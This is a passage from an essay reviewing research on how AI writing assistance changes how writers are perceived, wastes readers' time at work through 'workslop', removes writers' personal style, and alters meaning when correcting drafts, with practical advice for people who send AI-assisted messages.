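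Models make it harder to choose well if they improve weak applicants' letters more than strong applicants', because the letters become harder to tell apart, but easier if they help strong applicants more. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested this with 343 people who wrote job applications or pitches for start-ups. Each wrote about one field they knew and one they did not, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew which texts had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely it was that each author had worked in the field.

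On average, ChatGPT increased readers' errors by 4 to 9%, and readers became more willing to pay for a background check or market research. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately. Among those writers, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, perhaps because knowing a field's vocabulary made it easier to direct the model.

### How a model changes the apparent author of an argument

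Readers of a political argument form an impression of who wrote it and how firmly the writer holds the view. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how a model changes that impression. They define distortion as a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and through the writer's own text.

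In the main study, in the summer of 2025, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals from a list of 100. For each proposal, a writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's whole paragraph. Writers could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

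They made changes in only 23% of cases, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases, they preferred the model's paragraph to the one they had already written. When asked why, about half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out the cases in which writers had preferred their own version, since those writers would presumably not have used the model's. All 29 dimensions shifted significantly. These are some of the changes on scales from 0 to 100:

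| How the paragraph or its writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

The writers seemed to hold more extreme opinions with more certainty, and to be more cheerful and less angry. They also seemed to come from a more privileged background. The odds that readers would put them in a higher category were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income, and the odds that readers would take them for native English speakers were 4.1 times as high. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 50% chance that a reader would place a writer above some level of education would rise to about 84%.

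Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the AI versions made those impressions less accurate. Many writers, though, evidently felt that the model had only put into words what they meant but could not express themselves.

The model also made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had seemed confident gained only 2.6. The choice of model made little difference to the distortion, but the amount of material it was given mattered more. The average shift was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points, and about 5 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

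### Warnings, instructions and filters

Writers welcomed some of these changes. On a scale where 50 is neutral, their acceptance averaged 81 for seeming clearer and 35 for seeming more extreme. They still approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, perhaps because they had not noticed the change.

To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the exercise with 669 new writers and showed most of them a warning, once before they edited and again before they chose. One version included the sentence "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers concluded that ignorance probably wasn't the explanation. But a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence has changed the opinion they expressed, so some may have believed the warning and still missed the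 change.

A third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried instead to fix the model's output by instructing it not to distort the writer's position. The instruction made no significant difference. The AI version made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without it and 6.2 points more extreme with it.

The researchers then tried reranking, in which a model produces several drafts and software picks one. They used the ratings from the main study to train two more models. One predicted how extreme a draft would seem to readers, and the other used the bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The software chose the draft for which the two predictions were closest, penalising drafts that were too extreme more than those that were too moderate. This cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

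Writers liked the results less, preferring the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Readers tend to see a writer who sounds confident and clear as more extreme, so choosing less extreme drafts also removed about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity. A company that made its writing tool more faithful in this way would risk losing customers to one that didn't.

### When readers don't know, and like what they read

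Two further studies suggest that readers don't always dislike AI-assisted text. In one, 802 readers played a game with real money, in which they read a paragraph and decided how much of 20 pence to give its author. The author would supposedly receive three times that amount and choose how much to return, so readers who trusted the author had reason to give more. They gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other study, 7,996 readers stated their views before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their views 1.41 points further towards the writer's position on a 100-point scale.

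Most of this advantage came from the paragraphs in which the model had most changed how readers saw the writer. Readers of these paragraphs gave 2.49 pence more and moved 2.87 points further. Where the model had barely changed how readers saw the writer, the gain in trust was about half a penny, and there was no significant gain in persuasion.

These readers may have been misled, even though they had no reason to complain because nobody had told them about the AI. The AI-assisted and unassisted paragraphs came from the same people, whose honesty did not depend on which version a reader saw. Readers still gave them different amounts depending on the version, so at least one amount did not match what the writers deserved. This is the best case for treating readers' goodwill as the harm itself, because they relied on an impression that came from the model and could not correct for it.

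Readers may have trusted the assisted writers too much, or they may have been unfair to people who write awkwardly. The experiment doesn't show which, because the researchers paid every reader at a fixed rate instead of having real authors decide how much to return. Readers also found the AI versions far more informative, which may explain why those versions were more persuasive. Better reasons are a proper ground for changing one's mind, even if the writer didn't think of them.

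The researchers also did not assign high or low distortion at random. They selected pairs of paragraphs that readers had already rated very differently or very similarly. Because models changed weak paragraphs most, many of the high-distortion pairs probably compared a polished paragraph with a poor one. All the studies involved British participants and political opinions, and the writers had little at stake. Someone signing a letter to an employer might read the model's version more carefully.

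### Whether help levels the field

The most common defence of using a model is that it helps people who have something to offer but write badly. There is good evidence that models help weak writers, since the weakest tended to gain most in both the British study and the cover-letter experiments. If readers take an argument less seriously when its author seems poor or uneducated, a model that hides signs of poverty or lack of education may get the argument a fairer hearing.

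An experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues supports this defence for a limited kind of help. They gave some job-seekers on an online platform a tool that suggested corrections to their text but, unlike ChatGPT, did not write for them. As Abbas Nejad and colleagues describe it, the tool reduced errors and made the applications easier to read. Employers hired more of the job-seekers who had the tool and were no less satisfied with their work. If correct writing had been an important signal of ability, employers should have been less satisfied with the people they hired. The corrections seem to have helped employers see what applicants could do. But the experiment took place in 2021, when employers had little reason to doubt that applicants had written their own text.

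The defence is weaker when the model supplies what the employer was looking for. On Freelancer.com, a tailored proposal used to show that the applicant had read the job post and thought about it, and applicants who did that were more likely to do good work. When a model can tailor everyone's proposal, the applicants who did read the post carefully lose their advantage. Weaker writers may not benefit for long either, because employers stop rewarding tailored proposals once anyone can produce one.

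Employers who rely on work history instead of proposals favour people who have already been hired. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the platform. These applicants could make a proposal more convincing by spending another minute on it, but they needed a job before they could get good reviews.

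## Sending messages and documents at work: who does the work of reading

Employers on Freelancer.com could respond to a flood of well-tailored proposals by looking at work history instead. Tom can't ignore Priya's project updates in the same way, because they may contain something he has to act on. Tom and Priya also work for the same company, so the company gains nothing if she saves ten minutes and he loses ten.

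### One writer's minutes and everyone else's

Suppose Priya has to tell her team that a project is running late. The figures here are illustrative. Writing the update herself takes 25 minutes and produces 250 words. Prompting a model takes 5 minutes and produces 1,000 words, so she saves 20 minutes. Her colleagues read 250 words a minute, so each of them spends 3 extra minutes reading the longer version, plus another minute working out what she wants from them.

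Net minutes saved = S − (n × r)

S is the time the writer saves, n is the number of readers and r is the extra time each reader spends. The company neither gains nor loses time when n = S / r, which here is 20 / 4 = 5 readers.

| Readers | Priya saves | Readers lose | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes saved |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Break-even |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 48 minutes | 28 minutes lost |
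| 40 | 20 minutes | 160 minutes | 140 minutes lost |

Mistakes lower the break-even number of readers. If one reader in ten misunderstands the update and spends half an hour putting things right, the average time lost per reader rises from 4 minutes to 7, and the company loses time with as few as three readers. Readers can save time by skimming or asking their own model for a summary, but then they may miss an instruction, as Tom did after the round trip.

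The result depends much more on r than on whether Priya used a model. If she spends ten more minutes cutting the draft to 250 clear words, she still saves ten minutes and her readers lose nothing. If the model shortens her own rambling draft, r is negative and both she and her readers gain.

If Tom is the only reader, the company comes out ahead because Priya saves 20 minutes and he loses 4, but he still does extra work so that she can do less. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what counts as good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. One employee called it disrespectful when a colleague "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 18.9% complained that senders had passed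 work on to readers, and 63.6% expected senders to read and check the material first. People answered in their own words, so more would probably have agreed if asked about these points directly. They all worked for one large technology company, though, where AI use is routine.

### Detail without context

Length accounts for only part of the extra reading. Breck (2026), in *I Don’t Want to Read What You Didn’t Write*, describes people who build something with AI and then have AI summarise it in a design document. A design document is supposed to show colleagues a plan while they can still change it. These documents instead describe something that already works, "in exhausting detail, without context or perspective".

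Breck also complains about AI-written summaries of pull requests, in which a programmer asks colleagues to accept a change to shared code. The summaries list what changed, what stayed the same and any added tests, but omit why the programmer is making the change, how risky or urgent it is, and where they want a reviewer's opinion. Breck finds the same fault in AI-written tickets (requests for a piece of work) and meeting summaries.

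The sender may find such a text useful. Breck points out that someone who has prompted a model already knows the question, the constraints and the source material, and can skim the answer for the few lines that matter. A colleague who receives the same text has none of this background and has to consider every line.

Some of the detail may also be wrong. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an interview study of AI at work, a project lead at a software company said that an AI note-taker left out tasks people had been given and turned passing remarks into tasks. The study also describes a feedback loop in which AI notes affect who comes to meetings, and lower attendance leaves fewer people who can challenge the notes.

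Justis Mills (2026) argues in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* that machine prose suggests there is no good idea behind it. People who write about something they don't understand usually produce a mess until they sort out the idea, so clear prose has been a sign of clear thought. But a model will write clear prose about a vague idea, find weak sources for it and, if asked for objections, invent some for the writer to hedge against. The result has citations and caveats but may have no considered thought behind it.

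Mills adds that such prose is tiring even when it contains a good idea, because it has too much framing and its lists include pointless items. Mills concedes that it might contain a careful thought, "but it ain't worth checking".

That is a sensible policy for someone choosing which blog posts to read, but it is less useful to Tom, who needs to know about the delay however badly Priya explains it. Mills's experience is also weak evidence about how much AI-assisted writing is empty. Readers who recognise machine prose by its faults will not notice when they read machine prose without those faults, so they will keep thinking all of it is bad.

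### What the workslop surveys measured

In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, gave the name "workslop" to material produced with AI that "masquerades as good work" but does too little to move a task forward. One of them, Jeffrey Hancock, had helped define AI-mediated communication five years earlier.

A survey of 1,150 US desk workers gave them a definition of AI "workslop" without using the word. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 40% said they had encountered such content in the past month, and that they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. More than half were annoyed by it and 22% were offended. About half thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions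 and hurting team morale, study finds* reported that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop.

From the reported hours and salaries, the researchers estimated that workslop costs $186 a month per worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to some of the workers, because applying it to all 10,000 would give about $22 million a year. Applying it to the 41% who had received workslop, the more exact figure given in The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, gives $9.15 million a year, or about $76 a month per worker when averaged over the whole company.

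The estimate relies on people's memory of how long they spent on a bad document, and on their judgement that a model had produced it. It also doesn't subtract the time senders saved, or the time colleagues would have spent on a bad memo that a person had written.

BetterUp sells coaching, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents the survey's figures on the same page as a pitch for the company's "Human Transformation Platform". The figures may still be accurate, but the commercial interest is a reason to prefer the more detailed follow-up, even though it involved some of the same researchers.

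Liebscher and colleagues (2026), in *Workslop*, surveyed a representative sample of 962 American full-time desk workers. The 38% who had received workslop spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, or roughly 2% of a full-time job. The problem seems real, but it takes up a modest part of the month for most of those affected. Workslop may also come from a minority of colleagues, since *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) reports from the same survey that about one in five of recipients' close colleagues had sent them any.

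More than half of the workers (52.7%) admitted sending some workslop. In the first survey, only 18% of those who used AI at work had admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful or of low effort or quality. The two surveys probably asked different questions, so neither percentage is a firm measure of how common this is. Liebscher and colleagues found that sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over using it, worked for an organisation that encouraged its use, or did not feel safe speaking up.

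This supports de Fine Licht's warning against treating a hollow document as proof of laziness. An overworked employee who did their best on an unfamiliar subject can produce the same text as someone who made no effort. De Fine Licht argues that sending workslop is wrong when it substantially burdens others and the sender could reasonably have prevented this, but permissible when the harm is minor or working conditions make it unavoidable. On this view, a manager who sets impossible deadlines may bear more of the blame than the employee who uses a model to meet them.

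Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about people sending unreviewed AI output to co-workers (Southern, 2026, *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*).

### Messages from managers

A manager's message usually has several readers, who also judge the manager by it. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 full-time US professionals about supervisors who used low, medium or high AI assistance with a congratulatory message. HR Dive reported that more than 8 in 10 considered a supervisor sincere when AI assistance was low, but only 40% to 52% did when it was high.

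The more heavily assisted messages could still seem professional. Coman described "a tension between perceptions of message quality and perceptions of the sender" in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* A manager who checks only whether an email reads well will therefore miss the damage to how readers see the sender. Managers also cannot rely on their own sense of what is acceptable. In a statement carried by CORDIS, Coman said respondents judged their own use of AI much the same at every level of assistance, but became more sceptical of a supervisor as the level rose.

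According to SciTechDaily, Cardon and Coman suggest using AI for meeting reminders and factual announcements, and keeping it to a minimum for praise, motivation and personal feedback. Their sincerity figures come from a message of congratulation, so they support the advice about praise better than the advice about reminders. The figures are also consistent with readers finding John less warm when they learned that AI had helped him say thank you.

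Senior leaders are the most tempted to write with a model and can annoy the most readers by doing so. *Using Gen-AI in internal communications* (Jackson, 2026), an academic librarian's appeal to university leaders, cites a figure that leaders spend up to 24% of their day on electronic communication. Jackson replies that communicating is part of the job, and dreads leaders who can "triple your word counts". If a message to 500 people takes each of them one extra minute to read, the organisation loses more than eight hours, far more than the leader can have saved on writing it.

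Managers also distrust staff who use AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. The supervisors were not judging the quality of the work, so the experiments show that employees risk losing trust by using AI, but not whether their reports deserved less trust.

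### When nobody needs the sender's voice

People don't read a fire-drill notice, a holiday-request template or a list of equipment settings to learn about the person who wrote it. Readers of reference material also usually look up just one entry, so a long page takes them little extra time if the entry is correct and easy to find. A template can even save its readers more time than it takes to check. If someone spends an hour checking one and it saves 30 colleagues five minutes each, the company gains an hour and a half.

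There is some evidence that models write acceptable messages of this kind. In an earlier study, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon showed 887 working adults three types of AI-generated business message. Respondents rated them favourably whether or not they were told that AI had written them. All the messages came from ChatGPT or Google's model, so the study doesn't show whether they were better than a colleague's. Röttger and colleagues compared AI-assisted political arguments with human-written ones, and their readers found the AI-assisted versions clearer.

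Workers also report saving time. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, though most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) used a representative survey of Korean workers to estimate that generative AI reduces working time by 3.8%. That would be about six hours in a full-time month, compared with the 3.4 hours that American recipients lost to workslop. The comparison is rough because the surveys come from different countries and asked different questions, but it doesn't support the idea that workslop cancels out all the time people save.

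Suh and Oh, however, found almost no correlation between the time workers saved and changes in their output, because people mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. There is nothing wrong with a less hurried day, but if Priya spends her twenty minutes on a longer coffee break, she gets that time by making twelve colleagues search her update for the point.

Writers can use AI in ways that save their readers time too. Breck wrote an academic paper by hand and had AI check each paragraph against the source code and production records while Breck wrote the next. The AI caught omissions, inaccuracies and a notation mistake that four expert reviewers had missed. Breck also had AI write paragraphs from the same material, but the results were never useful.

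Breck made one exception, using an AI-written abstract unchanged. Having written the whole paper, Breck could tell at once whether the abstract was right. Mills also asked a model for an abstract, while revising somebody else's paper to a deadline, and at first thought the result looked good. But Mills was working on several papers and had only skimmed it, and noticed only after rewriting it from scratch that it included unnecessary material and stressed unimportant points. A sender who knows the subject thoroughly can safely use more of a model's text than one who relies on the model to explain it.

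### Before sending

- **State the request and the decision needed.** They belong in the first two lines, with a date if there is one. "Please choose between a two-week delay and dropping the reports feature, by Wednesday" tells Priya's team why they are reading. If nobody has to do anything, the message can say that instead. A model can't reliably supply this line unless the sender has told it what the request is.
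- **Send the notes if they suffice.** A client might need a greeting and a fuller explanation, but a colleague who knows the project, as Tom does, rarely needs either.
- **Read every line before asking others to.** Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The sender should delete any sentence they couldn't explain if a colleague asked about it. Adding "AI-generated, please verify" doesn't help, and one Microsoft employee described it as "subcontracting the work to ME". If something still needs checking, the sender should name it and say who will do it: "I haven't checked the March figures. I'll do it on Friday, so please don't send them before then."

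## Having a model correct or rewrite a draft

A writer who already has a draft can give a model a smaller job than writing from notes. The draft contains the facts, the request and the writer's own wording, and may need only spelling corrections. A light edit keeps more of the draft than a heavy rewrite does.

Suppose Priya's manager asks how the client came to receive the wrong March figures. This draft of her reply is invented:

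> I didnt check the March figures because my son was ill again, and I thought Tom knew to wait. He didn't, because I'd buried that in a long email. Two of the totals was wrong, I think by about 4%. I've rang the client and they were nice about it, but I dont know yet if they'll want the whole report redone.

It contains four mistakes: two missing apostrophes, "was" for "were" and "rang" for "rung". A light edit corrects those and leaves everything else alone. If Priya asks for a clearer and more professional version, a model might return this, which is also invented:

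> Due to unforeseen personal circumstances and a miscommunication within the team, the March figures were shared before final verification. Two totals contained minor discrepancies of approximately 4%. I have since spoken with the client, who was very understanding, and I am confident that we can resolve any outstanding concerns promptly. Looking back, this experience has underlined the importance of clear communication.

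The rewrite corrects the same four mistakes, but it also changes Priya's account. She had admitted that she didn't check the figures and that she had buried her instruction to Tom. In the rewrite, nobody in particular is at fault. Her guess about the size of the error reads like a measurement, and her worry about having to redo the report has become confidence. Priya might like the second version for these reasons, but her manager would learn more from the first.

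### How a program recognises a writer

A person's idiolect is their habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation, some perhaps carried over from a first language. Authorship attribution uses statistical or neural methods to identify a text's author from these habits. A researcher collects texts by known authors, trains a program on most of them, and counts how often it identifies the right author for the rest.

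Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, used attribution to measure how much of a writer's style a model removes. They trained programs on each author's original writing. Then they tested the programs on other messages by the same authors, first as the authors had written them and then as a model had rewritten them. The drop in accuracy is the Idiolect Erasure Rate:

Idiolect Erasure Rate = accuracy on original messages − accuracy on rewritten messages

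One of their programs is stylometric, meaning it works from counts of short runs of letters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same author. It averages the lists from an author's known texts into a profile and assigns a new message to the nearest profile. When Malik and Awan shuffled the words in the messages, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%, so it depends on more than which words a writer uses.

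They tested blog posts by 50 people, emails by 20 people from the energy company Enron, and news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, all written before generative AI. These are LUAR's results when the model rewrote the texts for clarity and professionalism:

| Texts | Guessing | Originals | Heavy rewrites | Idiolect Erasure Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 points |
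| Email | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 points |
| News | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 point |

LUAR matched 163 of 200 blog posts to the right person before the rewrite and 30 afterwards. For news articles, the change was tiny and not significant. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, and the rewrite keeps that subject, so the author can still be identified by topic. A program that used only function words (such as "the" and "of") became much worse at identifying the journalists, so the rewrite had weakened their style too.

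The stylometric program lost 38.5 points on blogs and 28.7 on email, less than LUAR lost on either. A rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, attribution program and set of texts, and a company couldn't present it as a fixed property of a writing tool.

Light edits lowered the programs' scores far less. When the model corrected only grammar and spelling, the stylometric program lost 5.0 points on blogs and 3.7 on email, and the loss on email was not significant. Malik and Awan also tested a grammar corrector that was not a generative model. It lowered LUAR's score by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for the heavy rewrite. Even plain correction removes some of what helps identify a writer, but most of the loss comes from rewording sentences that had no errors.

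Asking the model to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice reduced the stylometric program's losses, but most of what LUAR had relied on still disappeared. Combining more messages did not make up for the loss. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified all of them once it could combine eight original messages, but with rewritten messages its accuracy levelled off at about 50%.

Most of these results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and a better one might preserve more of a writer's voice when asked to. But size doesn't seem to explain the losses, at least for heavy rewriting. LUAR's score fell by 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on email when GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting, and by 60.5 and 52.5 when Gemini Flash did.

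A bigger limitation is that the programs don't recognise an author the way a friend does. LUAR had to choose from a fixed list of authors using the text alone, while Tom sees Priya's name at the top of her email and knows about her son. He may recognise her by a joke that LUAR would miss, or overlook a change in punctuation that it would detect. The programs were also trained only on original writing, whereas a colleague who had read only Priya's rewritten emails might come to think of that style as hers. Some people, such as an employee reporting misconduct anonymously, would be glad to lose the style that identifies them.

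### What shrinks in a personal story

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, counted 13 features of style, or markers, in 300 personal stories before and after rewriting. Unlike a fall in attribution accuracy, these counts show which of a writer's habits have gone. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking. Three models from different providers (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrote every story under each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third only to rewrite it.

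With the first prompt, all three models pushed all 13 markers in the same direction. These are some of the average changes:

| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words | −8% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

The figure for dashes looks large partly because the originals had so few. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

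The rewrites also changed how people told their stories. They contained fewer causal words such as "because", fewer clauses about doing or seeing something, and more abstract nouns such as "realization". They also contained more phrases such as "looking back", which distanced the narrator from the events. One person had ended a breathless account of a break-up with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 divided the account into tidy sentences and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying", which kept the facts but made the narrator sound much calmer.

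Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made almost no difference. Van Nuenen compared the prompts by expressing each change as an effect size, where 0.8 or more counts as large by convention. The average was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite". The prompt about preserving voice averaged 0.76, which is 32% lower than "improve".

That prompt was better at stopping models from adding things than from removing them. It reduced the effect on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the effect on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. Contractions were an exception, as their overall decline almost disappeared. The instruction could also backfire. One person had described seeing a stranger online change their name to "disgusting trash", getting worried, and messaging them to ask if they were okay. Claude, told to preserve the author's voice, added "Something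 inside me shifted."

The rewritten stories were also more alike than the originals. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features, which included the 13 markers, and the median reduction in variance was 26%. In another test, a program used only letter patterns and word length to try to match each rewrite to its original among all 300 stories. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. The test measures only the loss of surface style, since the content stayed largely the same and a person could have matched most of the stories easily from their events.

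GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, with an average effect of 0.60, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. A writer who wants lighter edits may gain as much by changing models as by changing the prompt. Van Nuenen did not ask readers whether they noticed the changes, but Röttger and colleagues' readers did form different impressions of people whose political arguments a model had rewritten.

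### Editing a model's draft back into one's own style

Some people instead let a model write the first draft, then edit it until it sounds like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, an online study with 81 participants and preregistered hypotheses.

Each participant chose six tasks, such as wedding vows or an apology, in which they cared about personal style. For some tasks they wrote the text alone. For the others they supplied details, received a draft from an OpenAI model and edited it to fit their own style, spending at least two minutes on each draft. The researchers used LUAR to compare the style of the edited texts with the participants' own writing and with the model's.

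Editing moved the texts away from the model's style and towards the style of the person editing, more than towards other people's styles. Participants swapped "cozy" for "comfortable" and "assistance" for "help", changed American spellings to British ones, and added religious language to eulogies. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts, even though the model had worked from details they had supplied.

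The edited texts were still much closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own. Each person's edited text was also closer to other participants' edited texts than to what that person had written alone. Editing only partly undid the similarity that the model's drafts had created.

The participants didn't notice the gap. On average, they thought their edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written themselves. When asked how they would like to write similar texts in future, 58 chose to edit a draft, 20 chose to write alone and three chose to use the draft unedited.

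Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have removed the well-known signs of machine prose and missed the others, or that LUAR may respond to features that people don't consider part of their style. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because participants' own writing came from different tasks, and someone who edits an apology and writes a eulogy alone will naturally write the two differently. The details were also fake, and people writing vows for their own wedding would presumably spend more than two minutes editing them.

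The study can't show whether a spouse or an old friend would notice what the writer missed. But it gives writers a reason not to treat their own sense that a text "sounds like me" as proof, particularly just after reading the model's version.

### When a grammar check changes the meaning

Changing a writer's claim is more serious than removing some contractions, which may be worth it for a clean text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models alter the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar. They used 86 students' essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with expert feedback and the student's own revision. They asked three models to revise the same first drafts and compared the results.

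One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready. The edit removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which no longer supported the conclusion.

This is alarming, but the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary proofreading than it first appears. In the main results, the models received the expert's feedback along with the instruction to revise for grammar. That feedback also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, which gave the models a reason to change the content. Without the feedback, they changed the meaning much less. On one measure, the shift under the grammar prompt fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. The prompt for "minimal"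 edits was also misnamed, since its instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

A grammar check can still distort an essay's meaning even when the average shift is small, because the measure compares whole essays and might hardly change if an edit reversed one comparison in the last paragraph. A writer who wants grammar corrected should ask for that separately, without pasting in the boss's comments on the argument.

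There is clearer evidence that models make unnecessary changes, known as overcorrections, when asked only to correct errors. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models on essays by English learners for which human annotators had recorded the necessary corrections. They measured precision, the share of a model's changes that matched the annotators', and recall, the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made.

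With a plain request to fix grammar and spelling, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 51.1%. The researchers then added the instruction "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase", with a short list of rules. Precision rose to 70.2%, but recall fell to 30.7%. For a text that needs 100 corrections, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Prompt | Corrections made | Corrections missed | Other changes |
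|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| Minimal edits only | 31 | 69 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, with eight examples | 41 | 59 | 21 |

For the plain prompt, the number of other changes is 51.1 / 0.576 − 51.1, or about 38, and the same calculation applies to the other rows. Some of these may be good alternatives that the annotators didn't choose. Still, a writer can't get rid of the unwanted ones just by telling the model to be careful, and a strict instruction leaves more mistakes in the text.

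Karpo and Chernodub got better results by refining the prompt and giving the models several sentences at once, which made the models edit each sentence less. Their best combination, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a precision of 82.3% on a separate test, meaning that more than one change in six did not match the annotators' corrections. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes another method, in which the model corrects the same text several times and software keeps only the changes that recur. This can filter out unnecessary changes because they are less likely to recur than corrections of real mistakes.

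### More effective, but less like the writer

Many writers will accept a less personal text if it does its job better. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. Counterspeech means answering objectionable content instead of removing it. The researchers asked 550 social media users to answer two posts each, one built on statistics and one on a personal story. Some wrote alone, some had one of two kinds of AI help while writing, and some wrote a draft for a model to rewrite.

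On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the rewriting group rated their replies 6.16 on average for effectiveness, compared with 5.69 among those who wrote alone. But they rated them lower for sounding like themselves (5.74, compared with 6.28). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt the replies expressed their real thoughts (6.18 and 6.35). Only the group with an open-ended chatbot, which could help from the first sentence, felt that their replies expressed their thoughts significantly less well.

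Before the model rewrote them, people's drafts were much like the replies of those who worked alone. The model made the drafts longer, more complex and more packed with information, and writers tended to consider replies with these qualities more effective. The writers were rating their own work, so it is unknown whether they were right. Readers might scroll past a long, dense reply about vaccine statistics.

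Li and colleagues argue that AI help could bring more people into such debates, because people who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. However, people with AI help were no more willing to post than people without it. The experiment does give a good account of why writers accept rewrites. They think the rewrite makes their message stronger and still says what they mean, and they don't much mind if the tone is no longer theirs.

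### Getting corrections without a new text

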